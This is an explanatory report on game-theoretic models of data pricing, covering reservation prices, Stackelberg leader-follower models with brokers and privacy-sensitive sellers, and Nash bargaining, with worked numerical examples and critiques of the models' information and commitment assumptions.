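# Game-Theoretic Models of Data Pricing and What They Assume About Sellers and Buyers

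## Data as a traded good and the terms the models use

Data pricing means setting a price for a dataset or for something made from one, such as the answer to a database query or a trained machine-learning model. Few of these products have a going rate. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that buyers and sellers of training data mostly negotiate in private, case by case. Each side has a price limit it would rather hide, and the buyer may not know in advance what the data is worth.

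Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists and computer scientists use it to predict what price buyers and sellers of data will reach. In *A Survey on Data Markets*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trace research on data markets back to a 1986 paper by Admati and Pfleiderer on traders who buy information from a monopolist. They sort the game-theoretic pricing models into three families: Stackelberg games, in which one party sets its price first and the others respond; bargaining, in which the parties exchange offers; and auctions.

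### What sellers sell, and who takes part

*A Survey on Data Pricing* (Pei, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of "price of data": the price of a phone's data plan, which has nothing to do with content; the price of a streamed film; and the price of a data product, such as a detailed weather forecast for a logistics company. The models in this report concern data products. Unlike a film, which comes in a fixed unit that a person watches whole, a dataset is usually processed by computers, and customers want different parts of it. One retailer might want sales to women in a single province, while another might want Christmas sales of electronics.

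The simplest data product is a raw file. A seller can also offer a subscription, which gives access for a limited time or to a feed that keeps growing. SchoolDigger, a provider of data on American schools, has three subscription levels at $13, $110 and $170, and Zhang and colleagues report that only the two more expensive levels include standardized test scores. Other sellers keep the file and charge for answers to queries, or train a model on the data and charge for its use. Selling answers creates a pricing problem because buyers can combine or filter cheaper answers to get a more expensive one. If the records of everyone over 50 cost $100 and the records of everyone over 30 cost $80, a buyer who wants the first set can buy the second and delete the records of the younger people.

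The owner of the data may sell it directly or through a broker, which buys data and resells it or sells products made from it. The broker is limited by the lowest price sellers will accept and the highest price buyers will pay. In *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets* (2019), for instance, a broker gathers personal records such as driving routes, sells deliberately imprecise answers to queries about them, and compensates each person for the privacy lost. Marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange or Snowflake connect buyers and sellers and host the transaction. One company can fill several of these roles at once.

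### Why data is hard to price

The cost of producing a dataset gives little guidance on its price. Collecting and cleaning the data takes skilled labor and computing, while a further copy costs almost nothing. In a competitive market the price falls toward the cost of one more unit, which for data would be roughly zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody would then have a reason to produce it. The seller also cannot set a price by dividing its costs among its customers, because the number of customers depends on the price. To recover $200,000, it could charge a single buyer the full amount or a hundred buyers $2,000 each.

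Data is also a non-rival good, meaning that many buyers can use it at the same time without leaving less for each other. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give location histories and medical records as examples. They argue that society may gain when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard their data for fear that a competitor will displace them.

Data is sometimes rivalrous. Some sellers protect individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to query answers so that they reveal little about any one person. Each answer weakens the protection, so every query from one customer leaves fewer for the rest, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Contracts can also create rivalry. An exclusive license is rivalrous by definition, and according to *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), even a non-exclusive license may lose value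 with each further license the owner grants.

That loss of value is a buyer externality, the effect on one buyer's payoff when another buyer obtains the same data. Between competitors it is usually negative, since a trading firm gains little from a signal that every other trading firm has. It can be positive between firms that do complementary work. *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) bases its theory of value on this dependence. Its players bet on the same random process, each knowing a different amount about its past, and the value of a piece of data is how much it helps a player in that contest. In some cases a player can give data away and be no worse off.

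Sellers also affect the prices other sellers get. Because people resemble each other, a platform that holds one consumer's data can partly predict what another consumer's data would show, so it pays less for that data.

Even with no competitor in sight, the same file has different values for different users. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, put this into a formula. Their buyer wants to predict some unknown quantity, such as next month's demand for a product. The precision of a prediction is one divided by its variance, and the value of data is

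value = α × (expected precision with the data − precision without it),

where α is what one unit of precision is worth to that buyer. Take a retailer whose forecast has a variance of 4, hence a precision of 0.25. A file that cuts the variance to 0.5 lifts the precision to 2, a gain of 1.75. If α is $40,000, the file is worth $70,000 to this retailer. To a smaller shop with an α of $4,000 it is worth $7,000.

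Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also allow the value of data to be measured by how much it reduces variance. The same records are then worth only a fifteenth as much to a retailer whose forecast already has a variance of 0.5 as to the one that starts from 4, whereas they are worth the same to both under the precision measure. The choice of measure greatly affects the most a buyer would pay, but it doesn't affect what people buy in this model, because each buyer has a fixed budget and spends it on whatever ranks highest.

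Buyers have to judge data before seeing it. The qualities that matter most, accuracy and consistency, cannot be judged from the file alone, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classes data as an experience good, one whose quality buyers learn only by using it. Buyers who cannot tell good files from bad will offer an average price, and at that price the owners of good files leave the market. A buyer can test-drive a used car, and what they learn is worth nothing to them unless they buy it, but a sample of data is useful even without a purchase, and a buyer who inspects the whole file can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, a version of Arrow's information paradox in economics. They add that inspecting the data cannot establish whether the seller had the right to sell it.

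### A seller at 30 and a buyer at 70

Suppose a delivery company owns a file of shipping records and will accept no less than $30,000 for it. The retailer from the last example will pay no more than $70,000. These limits are their reservation prices, the lowest price a seller would accept and the highest a buyer would pay. A reservation price is private when the other side does not know it.

The seller's limit of 30 comes from what the sale itself would cost, such as compensation owed to the people in the file or the loss of a fee that one of the retailer's competitors would otherwise pay. Making a copy costs nothing, and the money spent collecting the records is gone whether or not the sale goes through, so neither affects the limit. The limit can change when the seller's other plans change.

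At any price p between the limits, the seller gains p − 30 and the buyer gains 70 − p. At 50, each gains 20. At 35, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35. The total gain is always 40, so the price only determines how they divide it, and any price strictly between the limits leaves both better off than no deal. If the buyer's limit were 20, no price would be acceptable to both.

Under complete information, every player knows every other player's payoff function, including costs and valuations. Here, both companies know the 30 and the 70, so they can see that a deal is worth making and only have to settle how to divide the gain. Complete information is a demanding assumption. In the model by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, sellers even know how each buyer would split its budget between two equally good offers.

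The standard prediction in such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose each company secretly writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. If both write 50, a seller who writes more loses the sale, and one who writes less lowers the midpoint. Similarly, a buyer who writes less loses the purchase, and one who writes more raises the midpoint. Both writing 50 is therefore an equilibrium, as is both writing any other price from 31 to 69. There are also equilibria with no trade. If the seller writes 90 and the buyer 10, neither can make a trade happen alone without accepting a price beyond its own limit.

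Nash equilibrium alone therefore does not determine a price, and the families of models differ in what they add to it. If the seller can make one final offer, it asks for 70 or slightly less. If the two sides alternate offers, the more patient one does better. In an auction, rival buyers raise the price.

All of this changes under incomplete information, where at least one player is unsure of another's payoffs and holds probabilistic beliefs about them. The seller now knows its own 30 but can only guess at the buyer's limit. Most models tame the guessing with a common prior, the assumption that all players start from the same known probability distribution over what is private. Say both companies accept that a buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller offers a posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it price set by one side. A price of p sells with probability (100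 − p)/100, so the seller's expected gain is

(p − 30) × (100 − p)/100.

This comes to 10 at a price of 50 and again at 80, and peaks at 12.25 at a price of 65. A retailer with a limit of 70 accepts 65 and gains 5. A retailer with a limit of 60 would refuse, although a deal would have given the two sides a total gain of 30. The price of 65 is still the seller's best choice because it cannot tell the two retailers apart, and the second has an incentive to pretend its limit is 40.

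A price that neither side chose has the same defect. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) describes one equilibrium in which all trade takes place at a fixed reference price, and only when that price lies between the seller's and buyer's limits. A fixed price of 50 allows trade between a seller with a limit of 30 and a buyer with a limit of 70, but not between a seller at 55 and a buyer at 95, even though each pair would gain a total of 40 from trading.

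The common prior is hard to justify for a file that nobody has sold before. For standard goods, the range from 0 to 100 would come from past sales, but data is rarely standard, as the difficulties above suggest.

The price of 65 also depends on commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a price, or to a limit on future sales, in a way others believe. Once a buyer has refused 65, the seller would rather take 55 than nothing. A buyer who foresees this will refuse 65 and wait, even if they would pay up to 70. Free copying makes the problem worse, because a retailer that pays for a lead over its competitors has to believe that the seller will not supply those competitors next week. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses an unusual remedy, in which a platform hands a decision over to its users in a way that anyone can verify, so that the platform can no longer break its promise.

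### Two meanings of "reserve"

An auction reserve price is a minimum price that an auctioneer announces or enforces. It need not equal the seller's reservation price, and a seller who wants the most revenue will usually set it higher. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, restate the rule that Riley and Samuelson, and separately Myerson, derived in 1981:

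r = v + (1 − F(r)) / f(r).

Here r is the best auction reserve price and v is what the item is worth to the seller. F(r) is the probability that a bidder's limit lies below r, and f(r) is the probability density at r. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the fraction equals 100 − r. A seller with v = 30 should therefore solve r = 30 + 100 − r, which gives 65, the same as the posted price. The formula does not depend on the number of bidders. This seller will reject a bid of 60 in the hope of a higher one, even though the item is worth only 30 to it.

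Papers on data pricing often use "reserve price" for a reservation price. In *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets*, the reserve price is the total compensation the broker owes to the people the data describes. The broker would lose money selling for less, so this is a reservation price. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Mi, Han and Chen, 2025) likewise lists sellers' "reserve prices" beside buyers' maximum budgets, in a bargaining model with no auctioneer. A reader who took the earlier figure of 65 for the seller's true limit would put that limit at more than double its real value.

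The same gap between what people announce and what they would accept limits what each kind of evidence can show. Theory can show which price follows from given limits, beliefs and rules, but not whether real traders meet those conditions. In an experiment, the researcher can assign the seller a limit of 30 and the buyer a limit of 70, then check how close the participants come to the predicted price. Market records involve real money but almost never include the limits. Foster and Ødegaard had time-stamped bids from about 65,800 used-car auctions, but still had to estimate what the cars were worth to bidders and calibrate what they were worth to sellers. Data contracts provide far less information, since a license signed at 50 is as consistent with limits of 30 and 70 as with limits of 49 and 51.

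## Stackelberg models: one party sets its price first

A seller with a limit of 30 and a buyer with a limit of 70 can reach a Nash equilibrium at almost any price in between. A Stackelberg game narrows the range by adding an order of moves. The leader commits to a price, and each follower sees it and then does what is best for itself. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg first used the game to describe a few large firms selling identical goods.

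We can solve such a game by backward induction. We first work out the last mover's best response to every possible earlier move, then find the leader's best choice given those responses. If the seller leads, the buyer will accept anything up to 70, so the seller asks for 70 or slightly less. If the buyer leads, it offers 30. With the same limits, the price differs by 40 depending on who leads. The outcome in which a leader commits first, foreseeing the followers' best responses, is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

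Backward induction also rules out threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the seller leads and the buyer announces that it will refuse any price above 40. If the seller believes this and asks for 40, the result is a Nash equilibrium. But a buyer facing a price of 60 would gain 10 by accepting, so it would not carry out its threat. The model assumes that the leader can commit to a price but gives the buyer no way to commit to refusing one.

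The prediction therefore holds only if the leader can commit and knows how the followers will respond. Zhang and colleagues define a Stackelberg game as one with complete information and warn that real data markets may not meet this condition. In some of the models they survey, the leader is the company that wants the data, and in others it is the data's owner.

### A buyer, a broker and many sellers

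*Share*, a 2024 market design by Bi, Liu and colleagues in which the buyer leads, is one of the most complete of these models. In its example, the carmaker Ford wants to know what kinds of vehicle different customers prefer. It turns to the consulting firm McKinsey, which buys sales records from many car retailers to find out. Ford first sets a price for the finished data product. McKinsey then sets the price it will pay for the retailers' data. Last, the retailers decide at the same time how much random noise to add to their records before handing them over. More noise better protects their customers' privacy but makes the data less useful.

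In the model, a seller's quality, q_i, is the number of records supplied multiplied by their fidelity, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. The broker pays p_D per unit of quality. Supplying q_i costs the seller λ_i × q_i² in lost privacy, where λ_i is that seller's sensitivity to privacy loss. This cost is the seller's reservation price for that quality.

Backward induction starts with the sellers. Seller i earns

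p_D × q_i − λ_i × q_i².

A little more quality brings in p_D per unit and costs 2λ_i × q_i per unit. The seller stops where the two are equal, so

q_i = p_D / (2λ_i).

The other sellers do not appear in this formula, which is surprising because Bi and colleagues put competition between sellers at the center of their design. The broker takes more records from sellers whose data is cleaner or has been more useful in the past, but a seller who can sell fewer records adds less noise to each and supplies the same quality. Competition therefore changes the mix of records and noise but not quality or profit, so a seller whose data has been more useful earns no more than another with the same λ.

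Next comes the broker. Write Λ for the sum of 1/λ_i over all sellers. Total quality is then Q = p_D × Λ/2. The buyer pays the broker ν × p_M per unit of quality, where p_M is the product price and ν is the accuracy the buyer has demanded. Apart from a production cost that does not depend on prices, the broker earns

(ν × p_M − p_D) × p_D × Λ/2.

A higher data price attracts more quality but leaves a thinner margin on each unit. The best compromise is exactly halfway:

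p_D = ν × p_M / 2.

The buyer can now foresee that a price of p_M will bring it a total quality of ν × p_M × Λ/4. It values the product at θ1 × ln(1 + ρ1 × Q) plus a similar term for accuracy. Here θ1 is the weight the buyer gives to data quality and ρ1 is how sensitive it is to quality. The logarithm means that each extra unit of quality is worth less than the one before. Subtracting the payment and setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation for the price:

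c1 × c2 × p_M² + c2 × p_M − c1 = 0,

with c1 = ρ1 × ν × Λ/4 and c2 = ν² × Λ/(2θ1). Its positive root is the buyer's price, and the data price and each seller's quality follow from it. Bi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium.

An example calculated for this reference shows why setting a price first is profitable. It has two sellers with λ = 0.5 each, and ν = 1, θ1 = 0.5 and ρ1 = 4. Then Λ, c1 and c2 all equal 4, and the equation reduces to 4p_M² + p_M − 1 = 0. The buyer sets a price of about 0.390 and the broker pays 0.195. Each seller supplies a quality of 0.195 and earns about 0.0191.

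At this point one more unit of quality would be worth 0.781 to the buyer, twice what it pays. The buyer doesn't offer more because the higher price would apply to every unit, including those it already gets for 0.390. The broker reasons the same way about the sellers and pays them half of what it receives. The sellers have no suppliers of their own whose price they could hold down. The buyer gains from moving first because it can keep its price low, knowing exactly how much quality it will lose. It also ends up with less data than would be best for the buyer, broker and sellers together.

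### What the simulation measured

Bi and colleagues tried their design on 9,568 records from a power plant. The product was a linear regression model that predicts the plant's hourly electricity output from four measurements. They divided 9,000 of the records among 100 simulated sellers and kept the rest for testing. The broker bought 500 records in total. The buyer demanded an accuracy of 0.8, meaning the model should explain 80% of the variation in output. Each seller's λ was a random number between 0 and 1.

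Welfare, the value of the product minus the costs of privacy and production, reached 96% of its maximum in this market, compared with 90% under two simpler ways of selecting data. The buyer's profit was about 3.26, the broker's 0.10 and the average seller's 0.0005. Bi and colleagues attribute the gap in profits partly to the leader's advantage. They add that the buyer keeps benefiting from the product, while the others earn from a single sale.

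This simulation applied the same profit functions that produced the formulas, so its results confirm the algebra and show how large the effects are for these parameters. Because it involved no human participants, it cannot show whether real buyers and sellers would behave this way.

The parameters also account for much of the gap. By this reference's own calculation, 2.65 of the buyer's 3.26 is the value it places on an accuracy of 0.8, which is the same at any price. Without that constant, the buyer earns 0.60. The sellers' figure is small mainly because it is an average over 100 sellers. Together they earn 0.05, half as much as the broker, and the assumed form of the privacy cost guarantees that ratio for any data. The buyer, as leader, still earns the most, but six times as much as the broker rather than thirty-three times.

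The same constant inflates the welfare figure. Without it, the market reaches about 84% of maximum welfare, and sellers supply a total quality of about 8 when the best amount would be about 17. Across 500 records, that is an average fidelity of 0.016, so the records are almost entirely noise. The accuracy of 0.8 is an assumed input to the formulas, and records this noisy may not be able to produce it.

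### When sellers report their own costs

Bi and colleagues assume complete information, but under their formulas only the buyer needs to know other parties' costs. A seller needs only its own λ, and the broker needs no λ because it simply pays half of what it receives. The buyer needs the sellers' costs because its price depends on Λ, yet it is the party furthest from the sellers. A retailer's λ includes costs such as the legal expenses it would face if customers complained, which a carmaker has no way to observe.

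In Bi and colleagues' trading procedure, the sellers report these numbers themselves before the buyer sets its price, which gives the sellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose seller 1 in the two-seller example reports a λ of 0.6 when its true λ is 0.5, and then supplies what a seller with a λ of 0.6 would supply. The table shows the results, which are again this reference's own calculations and leave out the buyer's fixed value for accuracy and the broker's production cost.

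| | Both report 0.5 | Seller 1 reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data price | 0.195 | 0.202 |
| Quality from seller 1 | 0.195 | 0.168 |
| Profit of seller 1 | 0.0191 | 0.0198 |
| Profit of seller 2 | 0.0191 | 0.0203 |
| Profit of the broker | 0.0762 | 0.0746 |
| Profit of the buyer | 0.318 | 0.305 |

The buyer believes that quality has become more expensive to obtain, so it raises the price it offers. The higher price alone would increase seller 1's profit by 0.0013, but the seller has to supply less than it would like at that price, which reduces the gain by 0.0006.

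That loss is small because an honest seller stops where the last bit of quality earns exactly what it costs, so giving up that bit loses almost nothing. The loss is second-order, so if the seller halves its cut in supply, the loss falls to about a quarter, while the gain from the higher price falls only to about half. A small enough exaggeration is therefore always profitable, provided the seller's report affects the price. Seller 2 gains even more, since it gets the higher price on its full supply. Seller 1's behavior doesn't reveal the exaggeration, because it acts exactly as it would if its report were true.

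Sellers gain less from exaggerating when there are many similar sellers, because each one barely affects Λ. With 100 sellers at 0.5, a seller that reports 0.6 lowers its profit by 2.6%. The most profitable exaggeration is about half a percent, and it raises the seller's profit by about 0.002%.

Even in a market with many sellers, one that supplies much of the data can gain by exaggerating its cost. Quality is proportional to 1/λ, so a seller with a λ of 0.01 supplies as much as fifty sellers at 0.5. In a market with 99 sellers at 0.5, it can exaggerate its cost by about a fifth and gain almost 3%, nearly as much as in the market with two sellers. The simulation probably contained sellers like this. Its profits imply a Λ of about 1,270, whereas 100 sellers at 0.5 would give 200, so a few sellers with very low privacy costs must have supplied a large part of the total.

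Complete information is therefore a reasonable simplification in *Share* when the data comes from many small, similar owners, but a poor one when a single hospital network or telephone company holds most of the data the buyer wants.

### When the seller's side leads

Reversing the order of moves changes what the leader has to know. In *Privacy Data Pricing* (Bo and Chang, 2025), the leader is a platform that holds personal records and sells deliberately noisy answers to queries about them. The platform commits to a price schedule, and the buyer then chooses how noisy an answer to buy. The price is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the variance of the noise, and never falls below the compensation the platform owes to the people in the records.

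An answer is worth A/√σ to the buyer, where A measures how important the query is. The compensation is Γ/√σ, where Γ depends on how heavily the query draws on each person's record and how much weight that person gives to privacy. Less noise raises both amounts in the same proportion, so the outcome depends on how A compares with Γ:

- If A is at most Γ, no answer is worth the compensation it would require, and there is no trade.
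- If A lies between Γ and 2Γ, the two sides trade but the platform only breaks even.
- If A is at least 2Γ, the platform can make a profit, and the buyer takes the most precise answer on sale.

The middle case arises because a buyer facing a price schedule proportional to 1/σ does best by choosing a noise level at which it pays half of what the answer is worth to it. If that payment does not cover the compensation, the minimum price applies and the platform has nothing left over.

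Suppose A is 10, Γ is 2 and the most precise answer has a variance of 1. The platform charges 5, pays out 2 and keeps 3. A seller who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for that answer would charge almost 10. This platform cannot charge that much because the buyer would switch to one of the cheaper, noisier answers on its schedule.

Bo and Chang also study flatter schedules, in which the price is proportional to (1/σ)^p for some p between 1/2 and 1. Their formulas imply that the platform then takes a share 1/(2p) of the value, which is two thirds when p is 0.75 and nearly everything as p approaches 1/2. They prove that none of these schedules lets a buyer get a precise answer for less by combining cheaper ones. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on which price schedules it may use, which the modeler chooses in this model.

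The platform must know A to set the right price. By this reference's own calculation, a platform that mistakes an A of 10 for 14 sets its prices too high and earns 2.1 instead of 3. The buyer still buys, but takes a noisier answer. If the platform mistakes A for 6, it also keeps the sale but earns only 1.

Errors can do far more damage when a marketplace sells whole files at fixed prices. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sets a price for each dataset before buyers with limited budgets choose what to buy. Buyers can buy part of a dataset for a proportional part of the price. Each buyer ignores any dataset that costs more than it is worth to them and buys the rest in order of value per dollar until they run out of money or datasets.

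Suppose a marketplace offers one dataset to ten buyers. The first buyer values it at 2 and has a budget of 2, while each of the other nine has a value and a budget of 1.9. The standard price for an ordinary good is the one at which demand equals supply. The corresponding price here is 2, because at any lower price the first buyer could afford more than the one dataset that exists. At 2 only that buyer purchases and the marketplace earns 2, whereas at 1.9 all ten buy and it earns 19. Selling to nine more buyers takes nothing away from the first, so the marketplace, as leader, earns far more if it doesn't set the price where demand equals supply.

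Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show that the marketplace can always find a best price for each dataset among the buyers' values for it. At any price between two of those values, it could raise the price to the higher one without losing a buyer. This simplifies the search but makes the best price sensitive to small errors. If the marketplace slightly overestimates the nine buyers' values and charges 1.91, it loses all nine, and its revenue falls from 19 to 1.91.

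Several datasets have to be priced together because buyers pay for them from the same budgets. Suppose two buyers have a budget of 1 each. The first values datasets A and B at 1 each. The second values A at almost nothing and B at 2. If B costs 1, both buyers spend their whole budgets whether A is nearly free or costs 1, so raising the price of A adds no revenue. If B costs 2, the first buyer won't buy it, and raising the price of A from almost nothing to 1 adds nearly 1 in revenue.

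With ten buyers and three datasets, a computer can test all 1,000 combinations of the buyers' values, but with twenty datasets there are 10^20, which is too many to test. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the general problem is APX-hard, meaning that if a central conjecture of computer science is true, no fast method can guarantee revenue arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also give fast methods with weaker guarantees. One earns at least half of the maximum when datasets arrive one at a time, and another earns at least 63% when all datasets are available from the start.

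Even a marketplace that knew every buyer's value and budget could not always compute its best prices in a reasonable time, which undermines the usual assumption that the leader foresees everything. The guarantees also assume that the marketplace knows these values and budgets, but a real one would have to estimate them.

### Commissions and price paths

The leader can be an exchange that hosts data sales between other parties without trading data itself. Several Chinese cities have set up such exchanges. In *Optimal pricing approaches for data markets in market-operated data exchanges*, Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at the Shanghai Data Exchange, model how an exchange could support itself without public funds. In their model, the exchange first sets a commission, suppliers then set their prices, and a buyer decides how much data to buy and from whom.

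The buyer's benefit from x units of data is B × ln(x + 1), where B measures how much it needs the data. At a price of p per unit, it buys B/p − 1 units. A supplier whose data costs c per unit and who pays a commission rate of t does best with a price of

p = √(B × c / (1 − t)).

A higher commission therefore raises the price the buyer pays and shrinks the sale. The exchange weighs a larger share against a smaller total.

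Lyu and colleagues run simulations with costs averaging 10 and B between 20 and 45. By this reference's own calculation, with c = 10 and B = 30, the exchange's best commission is about 40%. Compared with no commission, the price rises from 17.3 to 22.4, and the quantity falls from 0.73 to 0.34. Across their range of B, the best commission runs from 28% to 50%. They note that governments often cap commissions. Any cap below these levels would set the commission, and the exchange's position as leader would hardly matter. They also concede that the charges in their results look rather high, because the model leaves out much of the cost of developing the market. In a second version, suppliers compete for the buyer, which lowers prices and increases sales.

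The players in this model have no private information. The exchange knows the suppliers' costs and the buyer's B, and each supplier picks a price between two public reservation prices, its own cost and the most the buyer would pay. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless call one of their solutions a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a term for games with private information.

*Dynamic Data Pricing* (Bo, Yang and Wang, 2025) removes private information in a different way, by giving all sellers the same costs and starting quality, so no seller has a λ to misreport. It uses the same chain as *Share*, in which a buyer moves first, a broker second and many sellers last, but lets prices and quality change over time. The buyer announces a whole path of prices. Sellers work continuously to improve their data, while random events push its quality up or down, and each seller's quality drifts toward the market average.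 The buyer and the broker only need to follow the random events that affect the whole market.

Solving for hundreds of sellers who all react to each other would be very hard, so Bo and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, in which each seller responds to the average quality and ignores its own small effect on it. The resulting strategies are almost an equilibrium. The most that the buyer or the broker could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sellers.

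In Bo and colleagues' simulation with 30 sellers, both prices start high and fall. They explain that the buyer pays well early on to encourage good data, then cuts its price as further improvements become less valuable. Their formulas suggest that the pattern comes instead from their choice of starting quality. The buyer's opening price is −0.7 times the starting quality, which they set to −1, giving a price of 0.7. If the starting quality were +1, the opening price would be −0.7, and the broker would have to pay the buyer to take the data. They describe their parameters as illustrative, and the falling prices shouldn't count as a prediction about real markets.

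The model also assumes a fixed end date after which quality has no value, so sellers' efforts drop to zero as that date approaches, whatever the price.

### Could the leader really commit?

A data exchange is probably the most believable leader among these. Its commission is public and applies to every supplier, so it cannot quietly change the rate for one sale. The model's weak point is its assumption that all trade goes through the exchange. Lyu and colleagues justify this by pointing to technical barriers, economies of scale and the tendency of large exchanges to attract more customers. But at a commission of 40%, the buyer pays 22.4 per unit and the supplier keeps 13.4. Any price in between would leave both better off, and once they have met, they could negotiate their next deal privately, as buyers and sellers of training data mostly do.

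Some sellers also use fixed list prices. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues mention Snowflake, where providers can charge per query or per row, and Bright Data, which charges per thousand records. A public list gives a marketplace some ability to commit, since other customers would notice a change. However, Zhang and colleagues report that data sellers also negotiate privately and offer discounts to some customers, such as large enterprises. A marketplace that has sold a file to one buyer at 2 would be willing to sell more copies at 1.9, so buyers again have a reason to wait.

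The platform in Bo and Chang's model is less able to commit to a price than its published schedule suggests. Its best price level depends on A, which differs from query to query, so it has to quote a new price for each one, and a buyer could respond by haggling. The platform can commit more convincingly by applying a single schedule to all queries, but then it gives up the tailored prices that the equilibrium requires.

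In *Share*, the buyer pays last, after the retailers have handed over their records and the broker has paid them. A buyer who had not committed to a price would then prefer to pay less. A signed contract can fix the price per unit of quality in advance, but it cannot easily fix the number of units, because quality depends on how much noise each retailer added, and retailers add the noise on their own computers. If the buyer and the broker disagree about how noisy the data is, they are in effect renegotiating the price.

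The buyer in the mean-field model has the hardest promise to keep. Sellers improve their data today because of the prices they expect later, but once the data has improved, the buyer would do better to announce a lower price path. To bind itself to the original path, the buyer would need a contract that covers the whole period and specifies how the price responds to every market-wide event.

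## Bargaining models: price settled by offers and counter-offers

When companies negotiate a data sale in private, neither is the leader, and either can propose a price, refuse one or make a counter-offer. The survey by Zhang and colleagues has only about one page on such bargaining and about nine on auctions. The few bargaining models of data pricing build on two older theories. John Nash's theory predicts how two people will divide a gain but does not describe their negotiation, while Ariel Rubinstein's predicts each offer and reply.

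### How Nash divides the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He started from what each gets if they fail to agree, which economists now call the disagreement point. He measured each person's gain from that point in utility, a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome, so a failed negotiation counts as zero for both. He then listed the conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

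- No other available agreement would make both people better off.
- If they lose some options they would not have chosen anyway, they still choose the same agreement.
- If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally.

Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's utilities must not change the agreement either. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains.

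His proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person exactly 1. No available agreement can then give the two people a total of more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement could produce a larger product. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the first and third conditions would require a gain of 1 each. Under the second condition, this answer stays the same when we remove the options that were not actually available.

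For the delivery company with a limit of 30 and the retailer with a limit of 70, the product is

(p − 30) × (70 − p).

The product of the two sides' profits is 300 at a price of 40 and peaks at 400 at a price of 50. When each side's utility is proportional to its profit, as here, Nash's rule always gives both sides the same profit.

The price depends on how much each side needs the deal, as well as on their limits. Suppose the seller is a small firm that badly needs its first few thousand dollars of profit, so that its utility is the square root of its profit. The price falls to about 43.3, because the seller has more to lose from a failed negotiation. Nash assumes that each person fully knows the other's preferences, including this kind of need.

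He also assumes that the two are equally skilled at bargaining. A common generalization drops this assumption and gives the seller a bargaining power β between 0 and 1, which makes the price 30 + 40β. This version is more flexible but predicts less, because unless we know β from another source, we can choose a value that fits any price between the limits.

### What happens if the talks fail

For most goods, a second interested buyer improves the seller's disagreement point, since the seller can turn to that buyer if the talks fail. A data owner can often sell to both, so the second sale goes ahead either way and does not strengthen the owner's position with the first buyer. But if selling the retailer an exclusive license means giving up a deal worth 50 with a competitor, the seller's limit rises from 30 to 50, and Nash's price rises from 50 to 60.

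*Pricing Mechanism in Information Goods* (Li and Wang, 2018) applies Nash's bargaining solution to a data provider, such as the owner of a digital map, and a company that builds an application on the data. Suppose the values that potential users place on the application are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the provider posts its own price, it charges the company 50 per user. The company adds its margin and charges users 75, which only a quarter of potential users will pay. The provider earns 12.5 per potential user, and the company earns 6.25.

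If the company and the data provider bargain over the user price and the division of revenue at the same time, they charge 50, attract half the potential users and earn 12.5 each. Bargaining doubles the company's profit but adds nothing to the provider's. Li and Wang see this as consistent with data providers' practice of posting prices on their websites.

However, the result assumes a disagreement point of zero, meaning that both sides get nothing if talks fail. The provider could still post its price of 50 in that case. By this report's own calculation, the two would then bargain only over the extra 6.25 that cooperation creates, and the provider would earn about 15.6, so it would have a good reason to negotiate.

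*Bargaining over Data and Analytics* (2026) adds a third party, a consultant who can help the buyer analyze the data. A buyer who negotiates with the seller and the consultant at the same time can keep more of the value the consultant adds, but may lose part of the data's own value to the consultant. The paper also finds that a seller may prefer an exclusive contract even when it lowers the total value. Sellers with strong bargaining power are more likely to do well by selling data alone, while weaker sellers gain from combining it with analysis or selling to several buyers.

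### When a better-informed buyer helps the seller

Nash's solution still applies when the value of the data is uncertain, provided both sides are equally uncertain, because they can then bargain over its expected value. In *Bargaining over Data*, Ray, Menon and Mookerjee (2020) use a generalized version of Nash's model to ask when a seller should give the buyer a demonstration that reduces this uncertainty.

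Whether a seller gains from demonstrating a file before bargaining depends on the seller's alternatives. In an example calculated for this reference, a file is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to the buyer, so its expected value is 60. If the seller has no other use for the file, the two split that value equally and agree on a price of 30. If a demonstration first reveals the true value, they agree on either 50 or 10. The average price is still 30, so the seller gains nothing on average from the demonstration.

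Now suppose the seller could instead sell the file exclusively to another company for 40. Without a demonstration, the price is 50, halfway between 40 and 60. After a demonstration, the price is 70 if the file is worth 100. If it is worth only 20, the seller goes to the other company and receives 40. The seller then receives 55 on average, 5 more than without the demonstration.

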